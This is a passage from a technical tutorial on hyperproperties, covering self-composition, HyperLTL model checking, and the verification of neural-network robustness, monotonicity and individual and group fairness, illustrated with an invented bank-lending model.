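To self-compose it, one writes the program twice and gives every variable in the second copy a new name:

```
if h = 0 then l := 1
else l := 0
if h′ = 0 then l′ := 1
else l′ := 0
```

Secrecy now becomes a trace property of the four-line program: if *l* = *l*′ at the start, then *l* = *l*′ at the end, whatever the values of *h* and *h*′. One execution refutes it:

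| | *h* | *l* | *h*′ | *l*′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the first copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the second copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The public variables were equal at the start and differ at the end, and only the secrets can explain the difference. If the programmer changes the second line to "else l := 1", a verifier can prove the property, because *l* is 1 after the first copy and both *l* and *l*′ are 1 after the second, whichever branch each copy takes.

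Running the copies one after the other works only if the first copy finishes. For systems that run forever, the copies run in parallel instead, so each state of the combined system is a pair of states. Clarkson and Schneider proved that for any *k*-safety requirement, there is an ordinary safety property such that a system satisfies the requirement exactly when *k* parallel copies of it satisfy the property.

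Two combined copies of a system with 1,000 states can have a million states, and three copies can have a billion. Some useful requirements need many more copies. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues consider a limit on how much a program may leak, since some programs have to leak something. A password checker, for example, has to reveal whether a guess was right. They measure a leak by how much one observation improves an attacker's best guess. If the program is deterministic and all secrets are equally likely, it leaks at most *n* bits when each public input leads to at most 2ⁿ different public outputs. A violation is a set of 2ⁿ + 1 executions with the same public input and all different public outputs, so checking a limit of one bit requires three copies, and checking a limit of ten bits requires 1,025.

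Self-composition also does not determine whether a system satisfies generalized noninterference. Refuting that requirement means showing that the system has no trace with certain features, and examining a fixed number of copies of the system cannot establish this.

### Refinement can destroy secrecy

Engineers often start from a description of a system that allows several behaviours, then remove options until they have a program. This process, called refinement, only removes traces, so it preserves every trace property that the description satisfies.

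Clarkson and Schneider show with a small example that refinement can break secrecy. A system's description allows it to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. A programmer then refines the system into one that always outputs the secret bit. Every trace of the new system was also a trace of the old one, but the new system reveals the secret. In the notation used for the one-bit program, the refinement reduces the four traces to (0, 0) and (1, 1).

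Refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets. These include all hypersafety requirements, such as observational determinism. In *A temporal logic of security*, Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) note that systems with observational determinism are therefore immune to attacks that exploit refinement. Generalized noninterference is not closed under subsets, because a refinement can remove the third trace that it requires.

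Compilers raise the same problem. According to *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019), a compiler preserves all subset-closed hyperproperties if the compiled program has no behaviours that the source program lacks. This guarantee does not cover generalized noninterference, so a programmer could verify that property for the source code and the compiled program could still violate it.

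Even without any refinement, the system that outputs 0, 1 or the secret can leak information. If it chooses among the three options at random with equal chances, the output equals the secret two times out of three, so an observer who sees a 1 has good reason to guess that the secret is 1. To exclude such leaks, Clarkson and Schneider define a probabilistic form of noninterference, under which the secret must not change the probability of anything a low user can see.

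### HyperLTL

Clarkson and Schneider wrote all their examples in set notation and did not define a dedicated logic. They believed that second-order logic, which can quantify over sets as well as individual objects, could express every hyperproperty, but it has no complete set of proof rules. Automated checking required a narrower language. Koleini and colleagues proposed one called HyperLTL in 2013, and Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues gave it its present form in 2014.

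An LTL formula is about a single trace, so it does not need to name it. HyperLTL gives traces names such as π and π′, and marks every basic statement with the trace it is about. If *a* is a basic statement such as "the output is 1", then a_π means that *a* holds in the current state of π. The whole grammar takes two lines:

φ ::= ∀π. φ | ∃π. φ | ψ

ψ ::= a_π | ¬ψ | ψ ∧ ψ | Xψ | ψ U ψ

A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers over the traces of the system and continues with ordinary temporal logic. Any LTL formula becomes a HyperLTL formula with a single "for all" in front. For example, the rule against writing to the network after reading a file becomes ∀π. □(read_π ⇒ X□¬write_π).

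Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes observational determinism for a system with a public input *l* and a public output *o* as

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) ⇒ □(o_π ↔ o_π′)

where ↔ means that two statements are both true or both false. If two traces begin with the same public input, their public outputs are the same in every state. A version of noninterference called noninference needs "there exists" as well. With *h* for the secret input, it is

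∀π. ∃π′. □(¬h_π′ ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′))

For every trace, the system must have another with the same public inputs and outputs, but with every secret input replaced by a dummy value (here, "false"). A low user can then never tell whether any secret activity occurred.

The logic is also useful outside security. Finkbeiner uses it to specify an error-correcting code, which protects messages against noise by making the signals for different messages differ in at least *d* places. This requirement applies to pairs of traces, since no single signal can violate it.

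HyperLTL cannot express every hyperproperty. For instance, it can require that every execution eventually responds, but not that all executions respond by some common deadline. It was introduced without support for probabilities, so it also cannot express requirements on mean response time.

HyperLTL is also restricted to comparing traces in lock-step, the first state with the first, the second with the second, and so on. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes a program whose public output goes through the same sequence of values whatever the secret is, but changes one step later in one branch than in the other. The HyperLTL formula for observational determinism rejects this program, which is a false alarm unless an attacker can measure time precisely enough to detect the delay.

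An extension of HyperLTL removes such false alarms by letting a trace repeat states until it lines up with another. But no algorithm can decide every formula of the extended logic, even for systems with finitely many states. Beutner and Finkbeiner's method treats verification as a game between a verifier and a refuter. The requirement holds if the verifier has a winning strategy. Otherwise, the method may not determine whether it holds.

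### The cost of alternating quantifiers

For finite systems, an algorithm can always decide whether a HyperLTL formula holds. This task is called model checking, and its cost depends mainly on how often the formula switches between "for all" and "there exists". Finkbeiner's survey gives the memory that it requires in the worst case as the system grows and the formula stays the same:

| Switches | Example | Memory required |
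|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Observational determinism | Logarithmic in the number of states |
| 1 | Noninference, generalized noninterference | Polynomial |
| 2 | ∃π. ∀π′. ∃π″. … | Exponential |
| Each further one | | One more exponential |

Strictly speaking, the logarithmic figure is for a nondeterministic machine, an idealised computer that always guesses right.

Switches make a formula harder to check. A tool can refute a formula with two "for all" quantifiers by finding two traces that together violate it. To refute "for every trace there is a matching one", it has to find a trace and show that nothing in the system matches it. The basic method builds an automaton, a finite graph that accepts exactly the traces that have a match. It then constructs the complement, which accepts exactly the traces without one, and checks whether the system can produce any of these. The complement can be exponentially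 larger than the original, and every further switch requires another complement.

The worst case may overstate how long checking takes. *AutoHyper* (2023) reports tests of a model checker on random formulas with one to four quantifier switches. The running time increased with the number of switches, but much less than the theory suggests. However, random formulas may not be typical of the ones people want to check.

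### What the model checkers can handle

The 2014 prototype verified noninference, observational determinism and generalized noninterference on systems with up to ten states, in about ten seconds or less. Its developers did not expect it to work on systems with 1,000 states.

Current tools go far beyond this. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) compares a new model checker of the same name with earlier ones on 120 published benchmarks, using a laptop and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. In one benchmark, a program compares an internal variable with a secret PIN, and the outcome affects the order in which two other processes change a public result. The requirement is that for every execution there is another with a different PIN and the same public result. OmegaHyper took 3.1 seconds to show that the program violates this requirement for a four-bit PIN, and neither of its two predecessors could settle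 that case. A four-bit PIN has only 16 possible values, but the benchmark involves about 10⁹ combinations of states.

OmegaHyper is a complete method, which means that with enough time and memory it can prove or refute any HyperLTL formula for a finite system. Other tools are bounded and consider traces only up to a fixed length. They can quickly find a short counterexample in a huge system, but usually cannot prove that there is none. The results reflect this difference:

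| Outcome | Benchmarks |
|---|---:|
| OmegaHyper and at least one bounded tool decided it | 76 |
| OmegaHyper decided it and no bounded tool did | 37 |
| A bounded tool decided it and OmegaHyper did not | 4 |
| No tool decided it | 3 |

Of the 37 benchmarks that no bounded tool could solve, 34 required a proof that no counterexample or example exists. The three that no tool could decide have between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ combinations of states and include two large versions of the conference-review system. The benchmarks provide little evidence about complicated formulas, because only two of the 120 have more than one quantifier alternation.

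Another obstacle, which Macedo and Pacheco point out, is that the existing model checkers accept only low-level descriptions of automata, circuits or state machines, which are far from how software engineers think about a design. They see this as a barrier to adoption. Their own tools translate from Alloy, a more readable specification language, so they could describe the conference in terms of reviewers, articles and decisions.

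A monitor that checks a trace property while a system is in use can discard each execution once it ends. Finkbeiner explains that a monitor for a hyperproperty generally has to store past executions, because any of them might conflict with a future one. If a bank monitored the more-income rule by comparing every decision with every earlier one, 10,000 decisions would require about 50 million comparisons. Better data structures can reduce this number, for instance by grouping applications that differ only in income.

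No HyperLTL model checker can list every possible input to even a small image classifier. The traces of a classifier without memory form a tree with one branch for each input, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible values per pixel, can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰. That is too many branches even though checking a tree takes memory only logarithmic in its size, however many times the formula switches between universal and existential quantifiers. Researchers who verify neural networks therefore apply self-composition to the network's arithmetic, using two copies of the network instead of two copies of a list of states.

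## Robustness, monotonicity and individual fairness as comparisons between runs

Seshia and colleagues surveyed the requirements that researchers place on neural networks and classified each by whether a single run can violate it. The table follows their classification except for individual fairness. In the table, ε is the largest distance that counts as close, ≈ means "similar", *c* is a chosen limit and *D* is a distribution of inputs.

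| Requirement | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a whole system | □(moving ⇒ dist > Δ) | Usually a trace property |
| Relation between input and output | ∀*x*: pre(*x*) ⇒ post(*x*, *f*(*x*)) | Trace property |
| Behaviour of a recurrent network over time | □(irregular ⇒ ◇alarm) | Trace property |
| Local robustness at *x*₀ | ∀*x*: ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *y*₀ | Trace property |
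| Global robustness | ∀*x*, *x*′: ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*′) | 2-safety |
| Semantic invariance | ∀*i* ∀*x*, *x*′ ∈ *X*ᵢ: *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) | 2-safety |
| Monotonicity | ∀*x*, *x*′: *x* ≼ *x*′ ⇒ *f*(*x*) ≼ *f*(*x*′) | 2-safety |
| Individual fairness | ∀*x*, *x*′: if *x* and *x*′ differ only in a sensitive attribute, *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) | 2-safety |
| Demographic parity | P(approve) is the same in groups A and B | Probabilistic hyperproperty |
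| Average-case robustness | mean over *D* of the largest loss within ε of *x* ≤ *c* | Probabilistic hyperproperty |

Individual fairness involves no probabilities, so *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) groups it with global robustness as a 2-safety property. Seshia and colleagues classify all fairness as probabilistic, which fits demographic parity but not individual fairness.

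Whether a requirement is a trace property or a 2-safety property depends on whether the right answer is defined independently of the model. If the right label were defined for every picture, robustness everywhere would be a trace property too, because one wrongly labelled picture would refute it. Without such a definition, the specifier has to compare the model's answers with each other. 2-safety requirements are attractive for learned models because they don't need that definition. For example, the bank can state its rule about higher income without knowing which applicants would repay.

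### The pair of runs that refutes each requirement

Monotonicity needs an order on inputs and an order on outputs, both written ≼. For the bank's more-income rule, *x* ≼ *x*′ means that the two applications are identical except that *x*′ may have a higher income. The output order is deny ≼ approve. A pair of runs refutes the rule if the model approves *x* but denies *x*′.

A formula for monotonicity can easily omit the condition that the two inputs are identical except for one feature. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, formalise monotonicity by comparing all pairs of inputs in which one chosen feature is at least as high in the second input as in the first, whatever the other features are. Applied to income, this would require an applicant who earns more to score at least as well as anyone who earns less, even with ten times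 the debt. Two applicants with equal incomes would also have to get equal scores, because the condition applies to them in both directions, so a model could satisfy the formula only by ignoring everything except income.

For semantic invariance, the specifier divides the inputs into classes *X*₁, *X*₂, … whose members mean the same thing for the task, and requires the model to give the same output for every input in a class. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a car-detection network, whose answer should not depend on the car's position in the picture. If the network answers "car" for one picture and "no car" after someone shifts the car ten pixels to the left, these two runs together show that the network violates the requirement.

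Global robustness fails if the model labels one picture "stop sign" and an almost identical picture "yield". But distance between pixels can be a poor measure of similarity, because a passing cloud changes nearly every pixel of a street scene while changing almost nothing that matters to a driver. Seshia and colleagues therefore also define a semantic version. It uses scene descriptions, which list things like the positions of cars and pedestrians, and a procedure *R* that renders a description as a picture. If the descriptions *s* and *s*′ are similar, then *f*(*R*(*s*)) and *f*(*R*(*s*′)) must be similar too.

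Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, split each input into sensitive attributes *s*, such as gender, and the remaining attributes *n*:

∀(*s*, *n*), (*s*′, *n*′): if *s* ≠ *s*′ and ‖*n* − *n*′‖ ≤ ε, then *f*(*s*, *n*) = *f*(*s*′, *n*′)

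If the network approves a man and rejects a woman whose applications otherwise match, it violates this requirement. With ε = 0, the requirement is the same as noninterference, with gender as the secret input and the decision as the public output. Boetius and Leue call this special case dependency fairness and consider it overly simplistic, because a developer can satisfy it by withholding gender from the network. The network could then still treat women worse based on, say, their occupations.

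Individual fairness, like robustness, has a local version. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes fairness around given individuals from fairness over the whole input space. Checking the local version could settle one rejected applicant's complaint, but the bank still would not know whether anyone else has grounds to complain.

### A chain of small steps

The simplest definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label:

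∀*x*, *x*′: ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′)

Unfortunately, on a connected input space only a constant classifier satisfies it.

To prove this, take any two inputs *a* and *b*, and suppose first that the input space contains the straight line between them. Choose a whole number *n* that is at least ‖*a* − *b*‖/ε, and divide the line into *n* equal steps:

*z*ₖ = *a* + (*k*/*n*)(*b* − *a*), for *k* = 0, 1, …, *n*

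Each step has length ‖*a* − *b*‖/*n*, which is at most ε, so neighbouring points must get the same label. Hence

*f*(*a*) = *f*(*z*₀) = *f*(*z*₁) = … = *f*(*z*ₙ) = *f*(*b*)

Since *a* and *b* were arbitrary, all inputs get the same label.

If the space is connected but has bends or holes, consider the set of points that such a chain can reach from *a*. This set is open because every point within ε of a reachable point is reachable. The set of unreachable points is also open because every point within ε of an unreachable point is unreachable. A connected space is not the union of two non-empty, disjoint open sets, so every point is reachable from *a*.

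The argument also holds when inputs are discrete. If pixel values range from 0 to 255 and each step can change every pixel by up to 2, then 128 steps are enough to turn any image into any other of the same size. A classifier that kept the same label at every such step would have to give a stop sign and a cat the same label.

Suppose the bank records income in whole euros and requires that a one-euro difference in income never change a lending decision. The no-income rule requires the model to deny every application with an income of zero. Lowering the income on any application one euro at a time eventually reaches zero, and no step may change the decision, so the two rules together require the model to deny every application.

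The problem is that closeness is not transitive, whereas sharing a label is. If *x* is close to *y* and *y* is close to *z*, *x* and *z* may be further apart than ε, but the definition still forces them to share a label. Semantic invariance avoids this problem as long as the classes are separate. The problem returns if, for example, the specifier puts a picture in the same class as every version with a smaller car, because a car that shrinks far enough disappears.

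Categorical features also break the chain of small steps between inputs, since a loan's purpose cannot change gradually from "car" to "house". According to Athavale and colleagues, two earlier verification methods relied on this and let the label change only when a categorical feature changed. These methods worked for fairness but not for robustness, where the label must be able to change even if only continuous inputs do.

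### Scores, rejection and confidence

One way out is to place the requirement on the scores from which the model derives its label. A score function *f*ᵢ is Lipschitz with constant *K* if

∀*x*, *x*′: |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f*ᵢ(*x*′)| ≤ *K* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖

Small changes may now add up along a chain, so the function need not be constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that labels jump, so they can satisfy such a condition only if they are constant. Limiting how much the scores can change does not stop the label from changing where the two highest scores are almost equal, so the definition must also specify what should happen there.

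Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the model refuse to answer. They add a label ⊥, which means "rejected", and require

∀*x*, *x*′: ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ *f*(*x*) = ⊥ or *f*(*x*′) = ⊥ or *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′)

A chain from a cat to a dog can now pass through a zone of rejected inputs. The zone has to be wider than ε, or one step could cross it.

Their construction uses Lipschitz constants to decide what to reject. Let *j* be the label with the highest score at *x*. If the input moves by at most *r*, the score of *j* falls by at most *K*ⱼ*r*, and the score of another label *i* rises by at most *K*ᵢ*r*. The model therefore accepts *x* only if

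*f*ⱼ(*x*) > *f*ᵢ(*x*) + (*K*ᵢ + *K*ⱼ)*r* for every other label *i*

Suppose "cat" scores 5, "dog" scores 3 and both constants are 2. For *r* = 0.3, the threshold is 3 + 4 · 0.3 = 4.2 and the model answers "cat". For *r* = 0.6, the threshold is 5.4 and the model rejects the picture.

This guarantees global robustness for distances up to 2*r*. If the model accepts two inputs no more than 2*r* apart, their midpoint is within *r* of both. The midpoint's highest-scoring label must match the label of each input, so the two inputs have the same label.

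The guarantee has a price. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary network labelled 85.7% of the test pictures correctly. The network that Leino and colleagues trained for robustness got 77.0% right before any rejections, and 58.4% both right and certified for *r* = 36/255, about 0.14. (Here the distance combines the changes in all pixels, instead of taking the largest one.)

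Athavale and colleagues use the model's confidence instead. Many classifiers convert their scores *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ into positive numbers that add up to 1, by a formula called softmax:

softmaxᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₘ))

The confidence, conf(*x*), is the largest of these numbers. The 2024 definition applies only when the model is confident about one of the two inputs:

∀*x*, *x*′: if ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε and conf(*x*) > κ, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′)

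Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found this too strict and proposed a symmetric version that applies only when conf(*x*′) > κ as well. In their example, a network is 95% confident that a picture shows a dog, and after a few pixels change, it is 60% confident that the picture shows a cat. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the first version but not the second. The second is probably the better choice if a person reviews all answers below the threshold, because nobody would act on the answer "cat" without checking it. This version is equivalent to the definition with ⊥ for a model that rejects every input on which its confidence is κ or less.

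All of these definitions have trivial solutions. A model that rejects everything satisfies the first, and a model that is never confident satisfies the other two. The specification therefore also needs to state how often the model must give a correct and usable answer over a population of inputs.

### Building the product network

Verification tools for neural networks typically accept a box of inputs, in which each variable has its own range, and a condition on one network's outputs. Boetius and Leue show how to bring comparisons between runs into this form. They surround the copies of the model with two small auxiliary networks:

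1. The input network takes a point from a box and turns it into the inputs to compare.
2. Each copy of the model processes one of these inputs.
3. The checking network receives the inputs and the outputs, and returns a number that is zero or more exactly when they satisfy the requirement.

The assembly, called a product network, takes inputs from one box and outputs one number. The model satisfies the hyperproperty exactly when this number is at least zero for every input in the box, and this condition is a trace property of the product network.

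For the more-income rule, a point in the box contains one set of applicant details *d* and two incomes, *a* and *b*. The input network produces the applications (*d*, min(*a*, *b*)) and (*d*, max(*a*, *b*)). The two copies of the model return scores *s*_low and *s*_high, where a positive score means approval. Ignoring scores of exactly zero, the checking network can compute

max(−*s*_low, *s*_high)

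The maximum of the poorer application's negated score and the richer application's score is positive if the model denies the poorer application or approves the richer one. If the scores are 0.4 at an income of 30,000 and −0.1 at 40,000, the maximum is max(−0.4, −0.1) = −0.1, so the verifier has found a violation.

The auxiliary networks are not trained. Most networks of this kind consist of weighted sums and ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The same components can compute the formulas exactly, because max(*a*, *b*) = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + *b* and min(*a*, *b*) = −max(−*a*, −*b*).

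For global robustness, a point in the box contains an input *x* and a shift τ with every coordinate between −ε and ε. The input network returns *x* and *x* + τ, clipping the second to the permitted range. The checking network subtracts the largest change in any score from the change the specifier allows.

Boetius and Leue use one copy of the model for each value of the sensitive attribute, so an attribute with five values needs five copies. The requirement is still 2-safety, because if the five answers do not all agree, two of them must differ. One could therefore also check each of the ten pairs of values separately, using two copies.

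Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work. They report that verifying global robustness was infeasible with the tools of 2017, but that later work on specific global requirements had changed this.

### What verifiers have proved

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues built a product network with Marabou, an existing verifier. Marabou cannot handle the curves in softmax, so they approximated them with 35 straight segments and a simplification that is exact for two labels. For three labels, the confidence can be off by about 0.17. The error grows with the number of labels, which limited the method to two to five labels.

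The networks had up to 50 neurons. One classified credit risk using a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and was correct for 71% of them. For confidence thresholds below 0.7, the tool found pairs of close inputs with different labels. By raising and lowering the threshold, it found in 45 seconds that the network was robust from 0.75 upwards. The tool also proved that, at a threshold of 0.5, the network's decisions did not change with gender (10 seconds) or age (11 seconds).

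Another network used data from COMPAS, a commercial system that American judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. At a nominal confidence threshold of 0.99, the tool took 26 seconds to find a counterexample to fairness by ethnicity. Because of the approximation, the network's true confidence on that counterexample was 0.969, so it can be almost 97% confident in a prediction that would change if the person's ethnicity were different. The tool took 171 minutes to prove fairness above 0.999, and the range between 0.969 and 0.999 remains undecided.

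A quick proof can also be a sign that a network has learned little. Athavale and colleagues proved in 50 seconds or less that a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 is robust for confidence thresholds above 0.5. With two labels, confidence never falls below 0.5, so a threshold close to that value excludes few inputs. The label can then change only where a categorical feature changes, or where the confidence stays near 50% over a whole distance of ε. The network was right 77% of the time, but about three quarters of the people in the dataset earn less than $50,000, so it may have learned to do little more than give the more common answer.

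Newer tools gain most of their speed by tracking the difference between the two copies. Suppose a neuron computes 3*x* for *x* between 0 and 1, and the two inputs differ by at most 0.01. If the verifier bounds each copy separately, both results lie between 0 and 3, so the bounds allow them to differ by as much as 3. If it tracks the difference through the network, it gets a bound of 0.03 on that difference.

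Athavale and colleagues used this idea in their 2026 tool, TwoSafe. The table gives the time it took to prove global robustness, with a two-hour limit.

| Network | ReLU neurons | ε | Threshold | One input confident | Both inputs confident |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Particle classifier for CERN | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | No result | 58 s |
| | | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2 s | 5 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | No result | 6,914 s |
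| | | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| | | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1 s | 11 s |
| | | 0.01 | 0.9 | No result | 11 s |
| | | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3 s | 7 s |

The 2024 method ran out of memory every time on the 500-neuron network. The proofs cover every pair of close inputs in the region, which for the activity network was the entire range of all 561 inputs. But the permitted differences are tiny. An ε of 0.001 is 0.05% of each input's range, which runs from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, the tool found a counterexample even to the symmetric version.

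*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the change in one of the network's scores. When its tool, SABRE, cannot prove the requirement directly, it splits the problem in two according to whether a chosen neuron has a larger value in the first copy or the second. Together with RaVeN, the earlier tool it builds on, SABRE solved 319 of 817 problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. It solved 109 of 230 problems on ACAS Xu and 33 of 158 on a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, where the time limits were up to two hours. Some of the unsolved problems may have no proof because the network violates the requirement.

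The sizes in this study are less impressive than they look. For images, Fukuda and colleagues compared two runs only when both pictures differed from one chosen picture by at most 12/256 per pixel, so the comparison was far from global.

### How much harder is 2-safety?

Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that 2-safety properties are "in theory" not much harder to verify or test than ordinary safety properties, but Athavale and colleagues called them "notoriously more expensive to verify" in 2026.

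The 2018 claim is right for testing. Each test takes two runs instead of one, and the tester does not need to know the correct output for either.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that verifying a single run is already NP-complete for the most popular networks and properties, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Verifying a comparison between two runs stays in the same class, because the product network is only about twice the size of the original. But the second copy squares the number of combinations of neuron states, just as it squares the number of states in an ordinary system. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so 50 of them have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, while two copies have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

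In practice, tools for single runs start to struggle at a few million neurons, while TwoSafe's proofs of global robustness are for networks with hundreds. Much of this gap is due to the size of the input region rather than the second copy of the network. The largest single-run proofs usually cover a small neighbourhood of one input. Most neurons are always on or always off there, so the verifier has to consider both possibilities only for the rest. In two networks with 2,068 ReLU neurons, Fukuda and colleagues found that an average of 17 neurons were not fixed on or off when an eighth of the input variables could change, and 406 when all of them could.

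ACAS Xu allows a fairer comparison, because its single-run properties also cover large regions. In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all of these tasks within 116 seconds each. TwoSafe needed between 146 seconds and almost two hours for its ACAS Xu proofs, and failed to finish one. The tools, computers and properties differ, so the comparison is rough, but adding a second copy of the network seems to turn a routine task into one at the limit of what current tools can do.

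How a network was trained can affect verification time more than its size does. The activity network in the table has more neurons than the ACAS Xu network, but TwoSafe verified it thousands of times faster at a threshold of 0.7. The activity network has fewer layers, and its developers trained it with a penalty that pushes many weights towards zero.

Leino and colleagues avoided the second copy by multiplying bounds for the individual layers to get a single Lipschitz constant that covers all pairs of inputs. Certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for an older method. Their method works only for networks trained for the purpose. The calculated bound was about 16 for the robust network but over ten million for an ordinary one, so high that the model would have rejected every picture.

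## Accuracy and group fairness as properties of a population

Suppose the bank requires its lending model to decide correctly for at least 90% of applicants. For simplicity, assume there are 1,000 possible applicants, all equally likely, each with a known right decision. The model can make up to 100 wrong decisions and still meet the requirement, so a single wrong decision does not violate it.

Like the more-income rule, this requirement is not a trace property, because two models can each satisfy it while a mixture of them does not. Suppose one model is wrong about applicants 1 to 100 and another is wrong about applicants 101 to 200, so each is 90% accurate. A third model copies the first for applicants 1 to 100 and the second for everyone else. All its traces come from the two acceptable models, but it is wrong about 200 applicants, so it is only 80% accurate.

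### How many runs it takes to refute an accuracy requirement

Suppose a model must decide correctly for at least 90% of 1,000 equally likely applicants. After 100 wrong decisions, the model could still be right about the other 900 and meet the requirement, so proving a violation takes 101 wrong decisions. In general, with *n* equally likely inputs, the smallest refutation has ⌊*n*/10⌋ + 1 traces, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The requirement is therefore *k*-safety for any fixed list of inputs, but *k* grows with the list, reaching 100,001 for a million applicants. Self-composition would join 101 copies of the model to check the requirement for 1,000 applicants, but a tester can check it by running one copy on all of them and counting the errors.

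Refuting the similar-rates rule takes even more runs. If the 1,000 applicants in the loan table are the whole population, proving that the gap between the groups exceeds five points takes at least 526 decisions, for example 300 approvals in group A and 226 denials in group B. With fewer, the remaining decisions could still bring the gap to five points or less.

On a continuous distribution of inputs, no finite set of runs is enough to show that a model violates the accuracy requirement. If a tester finds a million wrong answers, another model could give the same wrong answers and be right everywhere else. Its accuracy would be 100%, because a million single points have probability zero. (A neural network would probably also be wrong in a small region around each point, but these regions can be arbitrarily small.) The accuracy requirement is therefore hyperliveness, like the limit on mean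 response time.

In practice, a million errors in a million random tests would convince anyone that a model is inaccurate, because the tester drew the inputs at random. But the definitions of hypersafety and hyperliveness do not include how the observations were obtained.

### Sets of traces have no weights

A set of traces shows which decisions are possible but not how common they are. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least 30,000 a year, and banks in two cities use it. In the first city, 60% of each group earns that much. In the second, 60% of group A does but only 40% of group B. The model has the same traces in both cities, yet it satisfies the similar-rates rule in the first and violates it in the second. Any hyperproperty over plain traces would give the same result in both cities.

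Clarkson and Schneider solve this by having each state *s* in a trace record the probability *p*(*s*, *s*′) of moving to the next state *s*′. For the bank, a trace could begin before anyone has applied, and its first step would pick an applicant and record that applicant's weight. The two cities then produce different sets of traces, and the similar-rates rule becomes a hyperproperty again.

Under this encoding, probabilistic noninterference is hypersafety if the system has finitely many states. A finite set of traces can then contain every way of producing some output from each of two secrets, together with the probabilities. If the total probabilities for the two secrets differ, no further trace can make them equal. If the system has infinitely many states, some ways of producing the output may always be missing from the observations, and these could make the totals equal. The requirement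 is then neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness.

Requirements that compare or bound probabilities over sets of executions are known as probabilistic hyperproperties.

### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

The similar-rates rule is the lending version of demographic parity. Equal opportunity requires similar rates only among people who are qualified, which in lending means those who would repay:

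P(*f*(*x*) = approve | *x* in A and would repay) ≈ P(*f*(*x*) = approve | *x* in B and would repay)

On the invented loan data, the two requirements give different pictures:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio B/A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved, among all applicants | 300/500 = 60.0% | 200/500 = 40.0% | 20.0 points | 0.67 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 270/330 = 81.8% | 180/270 = 66.7% | 15.2 points | 0.81 |

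Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, write both requirements as ratios. They base demographic parity on the "80% rule", a legal guideline that the hiring rate for the minority should be at least 80% of the rate for the majority. The lending model fails demographic parity but passes equal opportunity if both ratios must be at least 0.8, and it fails both requirements if the rates may differ by at most five percentage points.

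The choice between gap and ratio matters most when approvals are rare. If the bank approved 6% of group A and 4% of group B, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap would be only two percentage points. The ratio requirement is also one-sided, since it does not stop a model from favouring group B.

A perfectly accurate model can violate demographic parity. In the invented data, 66% of group A and 54% of group B would repay a loan. A model that approves exactly these people makes no errors and satisfies equal opportunity, but its approval rates differ by 12 percentage points.

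Equal opportunity is harder for a real bank to check. The bank does not know which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it cannot calculate the rates from its own records without further assumptions.

### What a sample of 1,000 applicants can show

The true approval rates belong to the whole population, and the bank has only a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off a sample is likely to be. If μ is the true rate and μ̂ is the rate among *n* independently drawn applicants, then

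P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ *e*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*ne*²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ, the acceptable risk of error, gives

*e* = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

For an overall risk of 5%, the bank can allow 2.5% for each group. With 500 applicants per group, *e* is about 0.066, so the true approval rate is between 53% and 67% in group A and between 33% and 47% in group B. The gap is then between 0.07 and 0.33. This refutes the claim that the gap is at most 0.05, but leaves undecided whether it is at most 0.10.

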